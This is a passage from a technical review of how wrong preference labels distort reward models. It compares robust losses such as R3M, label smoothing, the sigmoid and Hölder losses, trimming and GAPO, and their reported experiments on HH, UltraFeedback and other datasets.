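Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between three types of error and concluded that the error rate matters but the type does not. Wu, however, found large differences between types at a fixed rate of 30%. The two experiments used different models and measures, but the errors they tested explain the conflicting results more simply.

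Besides random flips, Gao and colleagues used labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry formula at a raised temperature, and labels from a judge that adds normally distributed errors to the true rewards. Once the researchers had tuned these last two to the same error rate, they had nearly the same probability of a wrong label at any given reward gap, because the logistic and normal curves have similar shapes. With all three types, the right label is still more likely than the wrong one for every pair, so a flexible model can learn the true order with enough labels.

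Wu's targeted flips reversed every label in a chosen group of pairs, so a model could learn the wrong preference as a rule for that group. These errors follow a pattern, like the ones that turned the decision boundary in the example with quality and length. The two findings are therefore compatible. The type of error may matter little as long as most labels are correct in every group of pairs, but it may matter a great deal otherwise.

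Gao and colleagues tested filtering on errors that preserve the majority by removing all pairs on which the true reward model's confidence was below 80%, which left fewer than half the pairs. This raised the win rate when errors fell mostly on close pairs but not when they were random, because random flips are just as common among the pairs that remain. A developer wouldn't have the true reward model, so the gain is probably a best case.

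Later experiments used patterned errors more directly. The simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) include flips tied to a feature unrelated to the true preference, chosen to bias the direction DPO learns. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped HH labels according to response length to create a preference for shorter answers, and *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also made the chance of a flip depend on length. Both of these papers measured robustness by accuracy on test pairs, which may understate the harm. In the example with quality and length, a boundary that had turned by 24 degrees still ranked every ordinary test pair correctly.

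### Close pairs or clear pairs?

Wu's targeted test also seems to contradict the robot experiments, in which reversing the clearest quarter of pairs was disastrous. Wu flipped either the 30% of pairs with the highest margins or the 30% with the lowest. Flipping the lowest-margin pairs nearly destroyed what both models had learned, while flipping the highest-margin pairs left it largely intact. DeBERTa reversed the clean model's ranking on 40% of test pairs after the lowest-margin flips and on 23% after the highest-margin flips, compared with 20% after the same number of random flips.

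Bukharin and colleagues measured a pair's clarity by its true reward gap, which their simulator provides. Wu sorts the training pairs by margin but never defines it. The natural choice would be the difference between the clean model's rewards for the two responses. A signed difference would put pairs whose labels the model contradicts lowest, while an absolute difference would put near-ties lowest.

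We can roughly estimate what each definition would imply by assuming that the clean model's margins are normally distributed and that 67% of them are positive, in line with DeBERTa's accuracy. In a model with one feature, the sign of the summed margins determines which way the fitted reward points. The table gives this sum after the flips, as a multiple of its original value.

| Pairs sorted by | Lowest 30% flipped | Highest 30% flipped |
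| --- | --- | --- |
| Margin without its sign | 0.97 | −0.5 |
| Margin with its sign | 2.0 | −1.2 |

Under both definitions, flipping labels on the pairs with the highest margins should do severe damage, and flipping those with the lowest should do little or even help. Wu reports the reverse. A real reward model has thousands of features, and flips on close pairs could turn the reward vector in directions that this calculation leaves out. Even so, it is hard to see why those flips would nearly destroy the signal while flips on the clearest pairs did little damage. The results look as if the two groups had been swapped, although nothing in the paper shows that they were.

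An earlier experiment on the same dataset also conflicts with Wu's result. In *Secrets of RLHF*, flipping the 20% of HH labels with the lowest signed margins improved accuracy. Wu flipped 30%, but that difference seems too small to explain why one experiment found an improvement and the other a collapse.

The differences in models and training don't explain the conflict either. The robots' reward model was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, retrained repeatedly as the robot's behaviour changed, and the researchers measured the robot's performance. Wu fine-tuned pre-trained language models once on fixed data and measured their rankings and margins. Retraining a small network on its own robot's behaviour might amplify early mistakes. That could explain a more severe collapse, but not why flips on close pairs would do more harm than flips on clear pairs in Wu's models.

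The robot result is the more reliable of the two because the true reward gaps were known and the result is consistent with the mathematics of the loss. However, the experiment didn't include a matching condition in which the labeller reversed the quarter of pairs with the smallest reward gaps instead of the largest. Running both conditions on a language-model reward model, with the gaps defined in advance by a separate source of true rewards, would settle most of the disagreement.

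## Whether losses that limit outliers recover the lost fit

If outliers make a reward model underfit its clean pairs, a loss that limits the outliers' influence should restore the lost fit. Researchers have proposed many such losses, and most of them change only the pair weight, so we can compare them directly. The pair weight is how strongly a pair pushes the reward vector towards its labelled difference. For any loss that depends only on the margin m, it equals the downward slope of the loss at m, which is σ(−m) for the Bradley-Terry loss. The table gives this slope for the main alternatives, which the following subsections explain.

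| Loss | Margin −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| R3M, λ = 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| R3M, λ = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Label smoothing, 10% | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.02 | −0.08 |
| Noise correction, 10% | 1.11 | 1.01 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Sigmoid | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
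| Hölder, γ = 2 | 0.002 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.002 |
| Allowance for 10% random answers | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Only the ratios within a row matter, because changing the learning rate rescales the whole row. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a pair with a margin of −4 has about 55 times the weight of a pair with a margin of 4. This ratio is about 6 for R3M at λ = 0.1 and 1 for the sigmoid loss.

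### A cap on the pair weight

R3M, the method that Bukharin and colleagues propose, adds an offset δ to each pair's margin and charges a penalty of λ per unit. The loss for one pair is

log(1 + e^(−(m + δ))) + λδ.

Increasing the offset δ lowers the first term at a rate of σ(−(m + δ)) and raises the second at a rate of λ. The best offset is therefore zero when the pair weight σ(−m) is at most λ. Otherwise, it is just large enough to reduce the weight to λ, so the weight never exceeds λ.

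In the one-feature example, ten outliers with a labelled difference of −L oppose a hundred clean pairs. If all the outliers are at the cap, their total push balances that of the clean pairs when 100σ(−t) = 10Lλ. With L = 5 and λ = 0.1, this gives σ(−t) = 0.05, so the predicted probability on clean pairs rises from 58% to 95%.

| L | Bradley-Terry | R3M, λ = 0.75 | R3M, λ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
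| 3 | 72% | 77.5% | 97% |
| 5 | 58% | 62.5% | 95% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | anything from 45% to 90% |
| 20 | 49% | 49% | 46% |

A low cap restores most of the lost margin here, as expected from Remark 3.2, but the model still ranks the clean pairs wrongly once L exceeds 10. As with the Bradley-Terry loss, any convex loss gives all pairs equal weight at a slope of zero, so the sum of the labelled differences determines the sign of the fitted slope. R3M's loss, label smoothing and noise correction are all convex, so none of them can change the threshold of L = 10. Because R3M's loss is convex, Long and Servedio's theorem about random flips and linear models also applies to it.

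The caps in the language experiments were much higher, from 0.65 to 0.85. At λ = 0.85, R3M would not change the fit for L = 5, because the outliers' weight is 0.84, which is below the cap.

A low cap can also make the model overstate how strongly people prefer one response. If 70% of labels on some kind of pair favour response A, a flexible model with λ = 0.1 predicts that A wins 96% of the time. If only 51% favour A, it still predicts 90%. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the model learns the strength of a preference from the share of dissenting labels, and a low cap discards most of that information.

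### A theorem that covers the ordinary loss too

The main theoretical result for R3M, Theorem 4.4, bounds the error of the learned rewards R̂ and offsets δ̂:

‖R̂ − R*‖² + (1/n)‖δ̂ − δ*‖² ≤ (4/γ²) · (4s/n + C₀k/n).

Here R* and δ* are the true rewards and offsets, n is the number of pairs, s is the number of corrupted pairs, k is the number of possible prompt-response combinations, and C₀ and γ are constants. The first norm gives more weight to reward differences that appear often in the data's comparisons. When s is no larger than k, the bound shrinks as fast as the usual bound for clean data, so Bukharin and colleagues conclude that the learned reward can be as accurate as one learned without outliers.

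The theorem, however, sets λ to 1/n, and at that value R3M's best offset is zero for every pair in every dataset. In the theorem's version of the loss, the penalty applies to the sum of the offsets, while the rest of the loss is averaged over pairs. Increasing one pair's offset therefore lowers the average loss at a rate of σ(−m)/n, which is always less than 1/n, and raises the penalty at a rate of 1/n. In the pair-by-pair formula above, this setting corresponds to λ = 1, which imposes no cap. The version published at NeurIPS 2024 keeps the same setting.

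When all offsets are zero, R̂ is the Bradley-Terry estimate, subject to the theorem's limit on the size of the rewards. The same bound therefore applies to the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, which R3M is meant to improve on, so it cannot show that R3M is better. It also does not support the claim in the paper's abstract that R3M identifies outliers, because an estimate with no offsets identifies none. If anything, the theorem gives some reason to trust the ordinary loss when corruption is very rare.

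Even that reassurance is weak, because the constant γ shrinks exponentially as the limits on the rewards and perturbations grow. If these limits allow a perturbed margin of 5, then 4/γ² is about 90,000, and the bound on the squared error is below 1 only if fewer than one pair in 360,000 is corrupt. If the share of corrupted pairs stays fixed as the dataset grows, the bound does not go to zero.

### Label smoothing and noise correction

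Label smoothing treats each label as having a probability ε of being wrong. Its loss is (1 − ε) times the Bradley-Terry loss for the label as given, plus ε times the loss for the reversed label. Reversing a label adds the margin m to the Bradley-Terry loss, so smoothing adds εm, and the pair weight becomes σ(−m) − ε. The weight reaches zero at a margin of log((1 − ε)/ε), or 2.20 for ε = 10%, and is negative beyond that. A model can therefore still memorise a wrong label, but raising that label's margin past 2.20 increases the loss.

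Label smoothing reduces the reward model's confidence further. Random flips at a rate of 10% already shrink a margin of 2.20 to 1.52, and smoothing by 10% acts like a second round of flips, shrinking it to 1.13.

For labels flipped at random at rate ε, the noise-corrected loss of Chowdhury and colleagues subtracts εm/(1 − 2ε) from the Bradley-Terry loss, where m is the reward margin. This raises the weight of every pair by ε/(1 − 2ε) instead of limiting the weight of outliers. Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the ordinary loss on clean labels. With unlimited labels and the correct ε, it therefore recovers both the ranking and the margins, even for a linear model.

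With one label per pair, this correction can make the fit worse. The loss on a single pair keeps falling in proportion to the margin, so it has no minimum. A model that can memorise its training labels, including the wrong ones, can therefore lower the total loss without limit. At a flip rate of 40%, the weights lie between 2 and 3 at every margin, so pairs differ mainly in leverage.

Neither smoothing nor noise correction does much about high-leverage outliers. In the example with L = 5, smoothing by 10% lowers the probability on clean pairs from 58% to 56%, and a 10% noise correction raises it to 61%. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that the two methods shift the influence of an extreme outlier down or up by a constant but do not bring it to zero.

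### Symmetric losses

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, propose losses for which ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) equals the same constant K at every margin. One is the sigmoid loss, σ(−m). Another is the ramp loss, which falls in a straight line from 1 at a margin of −1 to 0 at a margin of 1 and is flat elsewhere. Under random flips, the expected loss on a pair is

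(1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(m) + εK.

This is the clean loss multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, so the same reward function minimises the loss with and without flips, for any flip rate below one half and any kind of model. Every symmetric loss is non-convex unless it is a straight line, like the unhinged loss 1 − m.

Symmetric losses also keep wrong labels from dominating training. In the earlier calculation with 5% wrong labels, the wrong pairs' share of the Bradley-Terry weight rose from 5% to 51% as the clean pairs reached a margin of 3 and the wrong pairs a margin of −3. Under the sigmoid loss, both kinds of pair would have a weight of 0.045 at those margins, so the wrong pairs' share would still be 5%.

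A drawback of the sigmoid loss is that it determines which response should rank higher but not by how much. If a share p of labels favours response A, and m is the margin by which A's reward exceeds B's, the expected loss is p − (2p − 1)σ(m). For any p above one half, this falls as m increases, so the best margin is infinite whether p is 51% or 99%. In practice, the margins depend on how long training lasts. Nishimori and colleagues prove that the correct order is enough for RLHF to improve on the starting language model. This is a modest guarantee, because a language model trained on such rewards may still favour a marginally better response as strongly as an excellent one.

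The proof also assumes that flips occur at a constant rate regardless of what the responses contain, although Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that annotators are more likely to mislabel similar responses. They do allow the rate to depend on whether the better response comes first or second, and argue that this case reduces to ordinary random flips because a developer can swap the order of any pair.

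That argument works for position bias when the order of the answers is random, but not for the paper's example of an annotator who favours GPT-4's answers over GPT-3.5's. Suppose GPT-4 gives the better answer in half the pairs, and the annotator never mislabels those but mislabels 40% of the others. By the formula above, a symmetric loss weights the second group by 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2, so it has a fifth of the first group's influence. Swapping the order of the answers doesn't change this. A fully flexible model would still learn the correct ranking, but a limited one may learn to favour GPT-4's style.

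The sigmoid loss can still reduce the damage from patterned errors. In the example with quality and length, 5 of 50 labels were wrong where the better response was longer, and 15 of 50 where it was shorter. Starting from zero weights, gradient descent on either the Bradley-Terry or the sigmoid loss first moves in a direction 18 degrees from the correct one. This error then grows to 24 degrees under the Bradley-Terry loss. Under the sigmoid loss, it shrinks to 11 degrees by the time the quality weight reaches 2, and the model correctly ranks a response that is one unit better and three units shorter. R3M ends at 10 degrees with λ = 0.1, but at 26 degrees with λ = 0.75, slightly worse than the Bradley-Terry loss. If most of the labels in one group were wrong, a model trained with either the sigmoid loss or R3M would learn the wrong preference for that group.

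### Removing the influence of extreme outliers

Trimmed likelihood drops suspect pairs from the fit. Mandal and colleagues assume that a known share ε of the pairs is corrupt, then maximize the likelihood over both the reward vector and the choice of which 1 − ε share of the pairs to keep. Finding the best combination is hard in general, so their algorithm alternates between keeping the pairs whose labels are most probable under the current rewards and refitting the rewards to those pairs. It stops when the likelihood barely improves.

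Because the attacker can also alter the responses' features, the method first rescales the labelled differences so that they vary equally in all directions, then filters out the extreme ones. This limits leverage, which most of the other methods do not. The final guarantee covers how far the trained policy falls short of a target policy, not the fit on clean pairs.

Trimming requires a good estimate of ε. If 10% of labels disagree with the rest only because the comparisons are close, trimming 10% of the pairs can remove all of those labels, and then nothing keeps the margins finite.

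The Hölder loss of Fujisawa and colleagues reduces the weight smoothly. It replaces the statistical distance behind maximum likelihood, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, with one that is less sensitive to improbable observations. In the form they use for training, the loss on a pair is

−(1 + γ)σ(m)^γ + γσ(m)^(1+γ).

The loss's downward slope is γ(1 + γ)σ(m)^γ σ(−m)², which goes to zero as the margin m goes to minus infinity, so the loss is redescending. At γ = 2, the value used in most of the paper's experiments, the slope is six times the square of the sigmoid loss's slope. The losses at margins m and −m then always sum to −1, so this version is also symmetric and has the same protection against random flips.

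Fujisawa and colleagues state that no earlier variant of DPO is redescending, but Dr. DPO, a variant based on distributionally robust optimisation, seems to be an exception. It minimises −β′ times the logarithm of the average of σ(m)^(1/β′), where β′ is a setting of the method. In the gradient, each pair has weight σ(m)^(1/β′) σ(−m), divided by that average. For a strongly contradicted pair, the numerator approaches zero while the clean pairs keep the average well above zero, so its weight approaches zero. The theorem's conclusion differs because the loss there covers only flipped pairs, and the average then approaches zero too.

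Christiano and colleagues' older method, which allows for random answers, also has a redescending loss. It gives a label the probability (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m), with ε = 5%. Once the predicted margin strongly contradicts a label, the label is treated as a random answer, and further disagreement hardly changes its probability. Unlike the symmetric losses, this method can recover the true margins as well as the order, if flips are random and ε is correct. *When Human Preferences Flip* extends the method by letting the flip probability vary from pair to pair. This suits patterned errors better, but the model must learn the error pattern as well as the reward.

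### When the starting point decides the result

A loss that flattens out on both sides can't be convex, so training may settle in a poor solution when a better one exists. In the one-feature example with L = 20, the total sigmoid loss is 55 when the model's slope is zero. It approaches 10 as the slope becomes large and positive, where the model ranks all 100 clean pairs correctly and doesn't fit the ten outliers. But the loss also has a shallow minimum of 53.7 at a slope of −0.09, where the model ranks every clean pair wrongly. Gradient descent from zero ends up there because the outliers' leverage determines the first step.

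Trimming can fail in the same way. If the algorithm starts from the Bradley-Terry fit, whose slope is −0.05, the clean pairs have the lowest probabilities, so it discards ten of them. It then refits the rewards to the other 90 clean pairs and all ten outliers, and the slope is negative again.

With L = 5, both methods start in the right direction and then remove almost all of the outliers' influence. Non-convex losses can therefore correct a model whose initial ranking is mostly right, but they may reinforce a wrong initial ranking. Starting from a pre-trained language model should help on common comparisons, but it helps less on unusual kinds of prompts, where a few mislabelled pairs may set the initial direction.

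### Correct labels that look like outliers

A loss that depends only on the margin cannot distinguish a wrong label from a correct one on a pair that the model ranks incorrectly. For example, a short, correct answer may start with a lower reward than a longer, worse one because the model has learned that longer answers are usually better. The Bradley-Terry loss would give this pair nearly full weight until the model learned the exception, while the sigmoid loss would give it almost no weight.

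Suppose such a pair has a margin of −4 and the model can correct it through a feature that no other pair shares. At the same small step size, raising the margin to zero takes about 13 times as many steps under the sigmoid loss as under the Bradley-Terry loss, and about 58 times as many under the Hölder loss with γ = 2. A model trained for a single epoch may never learn that exception, and Verhoeven and colleagues' results suggest that such exceptions are common in human preference data.

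Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge a version of this drawback. They expect R3M to treat data as outliers where the true reward changes abruptly, which improves learning elsewhere but not in those regions. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the regions contain. The true reward plausibly changes abruptly between requests a model should answer and similar ones it should refuse, and few developers would want the reward model to underfit there.

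### Reweighting methods from 2026

*Learning Where It Matters* proposes GAPO, which bases each pair's weight on how fragile its margin is rather than how large. At each step, GAPO finds the small change in the model's parameters that would most reduce the current batch's average margin, then measures how far that change would lower each pair's margin. Pairs whose margins would fall furthest get the least weight. To a first approximation, the fall is proportional to the size of the margin's gradient times that gradient's alignment with the batch's average gradient, so GAPO also limits a form of leverage.

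The researchers corrupted some of the labels and recorded which pairs then received the smallest weights. Corrupted pairs were over-represented among them, so the method reduced the influence of wrong labels.

This result is surprising given the formula. Reversing a label reverses the sign of its margin, and so the sign of its fall. The average fall across a batch is positive, so if clean pairs are the majority and their gradients mostly point the same way, flipped pairs should have negative falls and receive more weight than clean ones. Each pair's own gradient also contributes to the batch average, which would make the fall positive for pairs that have little in common with the rest. But a random flip doesn't change the size of a pair's gradient, so a difference between clean and flipped pairs would have to develop during training. The evidence that GAPO works in practice is stronger than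 the evidence that wrong labels are inherently fragile.

Another approach restricts the features and leaves the pair weight unchanged. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) builds each reward from a set of non-negative factors and uses a prior that keeps most of them near zero, with the aim of stopping the model from relying on incidental features such as length. This could limit how far patterned errors turn the decision boundary, but a wrong label on a factor that the model does use would still have a strong influence.

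### Tests on held-out pairs

Researchers need to compare margins and rankings on clean pairs to find out whether a robust loss recovers the lost fit. The clearest ranking test comes from Nishimori and colleagues, who used pairs of handwritten digits in which the larger digit has the higher reward. They drew 10,000 labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, flipped up to 40% of them at random and trained a small image network for 100 epochs. The table gives the share of test pairs on which the network ranked the larger digit higher.

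| Labels flipped | Bradley-Terry | Unhinged | Ramp | Sigmoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 89.8% | 77.7% | 92.2% | 91.2% |
| 10% | 80.8% | 76.9% | 89.9% | 88.9% |
| 20% | 73.9% | 74.0% | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| 30% | 66.2% | 70.0% | 82.2% | 80.9% |
| 40% | 58.3% | 61.6% | 70.8% | 68.8% |

At a flip rate of 30%, the sigmoid loss recovered 14.7 of the 23.6 points lost with the Bradley-Terry loss. This is strong evidence that a different loss can restore the ranking of clean pairs, but weaker evidence for the first view, because the network trained for 100 epochs and could memorise the labels. At a flip rate of 10%, the drop with the Bradley-Terry loss was 9 points, compared with 0.9 points in Wu's single-epoch experiment on HH. A loss that gives little weight to contradicted labels also discourages memorisation, so the third view predicts the same improvement.

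The unhinged loss is an example of a robust loss that underfits. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the accuracy of a reward model trained with it by less than a point, but even without flips the model was 12 points less accurate than one trained with the ordinary loss. The unhinged loss gives all pairs the same weight throughout training, so training never puts more weight on the pairs the model still ranks wrongly.

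*Learning Where It Matters* measured accuracy on held-out HH pairs after training Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, on data with some labels flipped. GAPO was more accurate than the other robust methods under both random and length-dependent flips. Dr. DPO fell below ordinary DPO when length-dependent flips reached 20%, so a method that helps with random errors can do harm when the errors follow a pattern. Held-out accuracy does not show whether the margins recovered.

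Fujisawa and colleagues provide indirect evidence of how well the model fits its training pairs. They flipped the labels of 40% of 10,000 pairs of film-review continuations, trained GPT-2 Large with the Hölder loss for three epochs, and flagged the labels to which the model gave the lowest probability. With γ = 2, the method flagged about 2,370 labels, 93% of which had been flipped. With γ = 6, it flagged about 4,120, of which 83% had been flipped. The second set contained about 86% of all the flipped labels, so the model had not memorised most of them. It also contained about 690 of the 6,000 clean labels, or 11%, which the model must have fitted relatively poorly. The researchers had already removed the closest pairs, so the method would probably flag more clean labels by mistake in ordinary preference data.

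### Tests on generated responses

Most experiments with large language models measure the quality of the final responses instead. Bukharin and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with several methods on the original HH and Reddit summarisation labels. Claude 3 compared each trained model's responses with those from the model before preference training, and a response counted as a win only if Claude preferred it whichever of the two was shown first.

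| Method | Win rate, dialogue | Win rate, summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 57.2% ± 3.9 | 60.0% ± 1.0 |
| R3M with DPO | 63.5% ± 3.2 | 62.3% ± 0.2 |
| SLiC-HF | 62.6% ± 1.5 | 59.5% ± 0.5 |
| DPO after filtering | 53.3% ± 0.7 | 63.2% ± 0.7 |

R3M beat DPO on both tasks, and also when the researchers flipped 10% or 20% of the labels. But it is doubtful that limiting outliers explains the six-point gain on dialogue. R3M gave a positive offset to only 1.2% of the HH pairs. The cap on each pair's weight was at least 0.75, so R3M reduced the weight of each of these pairs by at most 0.25. The total reduction was therefore at most 0.3% of the weight the dataset would have if every pair had full weight. These pairs could matter more if they had high leverage. But SLiC-HF did almost as well on dialogue with a hinge loss, which gives full weight to every pair below a target margin and so doesn't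 limit outliers any more than DPO does. Differences in tuning and chance variation between runs are at least as plausible as explanations.

In the robot experiments, the researchers set aside pairs of clips with unflipped labels to measure how accurately the reward models ranked them, but they report only the robots' returns.

Nishimori and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B for one epoch on 20,000 pairs from HH and, separately, from UltraFeedback. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each trained model's responses were more helpful than reference responses.

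| Loss | HH, no flips | HH, 40% flips | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| Label smoothing | 84.3% | 79.7% | 60.2% | 54.4% |
| Noise correction | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| Ramp | 85.5% | 79.7% | 61.2% | 59.5% |
| Sigmoid | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

On HH, the sigmoid loss led DPO by 1.3 points without added flips and by 2.5 points with 40% of the labels flipped. About half of the larger lead was therefore not due to the added errors. It might reflect errors already in HH or a better loss for this task. On UltraFeedback, the lead grew from 3.0 to 5.2 points. The sigmoid loss thus recovered at most 1.2 of the 4.9 points that DPO lost to flips on HH, and at most 2.2 of the 4.8 points it lost on UltraFeedback. The averages cover ten rounds of generated responses, which do not capture differences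 between training runs.

Label smoothing and noise correction brought no clear benefit at a flip rate of 40%, even though the researchers gave both methods the true flip rate. Short training may explain this. While the margins are close to zero, all pairs have nearly equal weight under any of these losses, so smoothing and correction mostly change the size of each update rather than its direction. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale their updates, largely cancel this change.

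At a larger scale, Fujisawa and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in OASST1, a multilingual set of conversations, and used GPT-4 as the judge. Models trained with the Hölder loss won 63.1% of comparisons at 8 billion parameters and 64.7% at 12 billion, compared with 58.0% and 60.2% for DPO. This lead of about five points can't be credited entirely to robustness without a matching comparison on unflipped labels.

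*Learning Where It Matters* trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses to user instructions. When 20% of the labels were flipped, GAPO's score fell from 35.7% to 27.8%. The score of SimPO, a relative of DPO with no special protection against errors, fell from 32.1% to 25.1%. GAPO scored higher in both conditions but dropped more, by 7.9 points compared with 7.0. Dr. DPO scored 27.4% with flipped labels, almost the same as GAPO.

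### Cleaning the data instead

Developers can also use a robust loss to find suspect labels, delete them and then train with the ordinary loss. Fujisawa and colleagues did this with HH, using the Hölder loss to flag about a quarter of the labels as wrong. Ordinary DPO on the cleaned data had a higher win rate than the Hölder loss on the full data. They reason that a simpler loss can align a model more effectively once the errors are gone. This is consistent with a drawback of redescending losses, which give little weight to hard clean pairs. The ordinary loss can give full weight to any hard pairs that remain after cleaning.

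Bukharin and colleagues got the opposite result from filtering on the same dataset. Filtering lowered DPO's win rate on HH dialogue from 57.2% to 53.3%, although it raised the win rate on summaries from 60.0% to 63.2%, slightly above R3M. Their filter used an ordinary DPO model to score the pairs and kept only those whose margin exceeded a threshold. Such a filter can discard close pairs with correct labels, and any distortion in the scoring model affects which pairs it keeps. The Hölder loss reduces the influence of wrong labels on the scoring model. The two experiments also used different language models and judges, so filter quality is only one possible reason their results differ.

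An average win rate can also hide what cleaning removes. Fujisawa and colleagues inspected the deleted HH pairs and found many in which a model should refuse the prompt but both responses gave information. Labels on such pairs are inconsistent, so deleting them may well help on average. But these pairs also contain some of the dataset's evidence about which of two unsafe answers is worse, and losing that evidence would hardly affect a general comparison of helpfulness.
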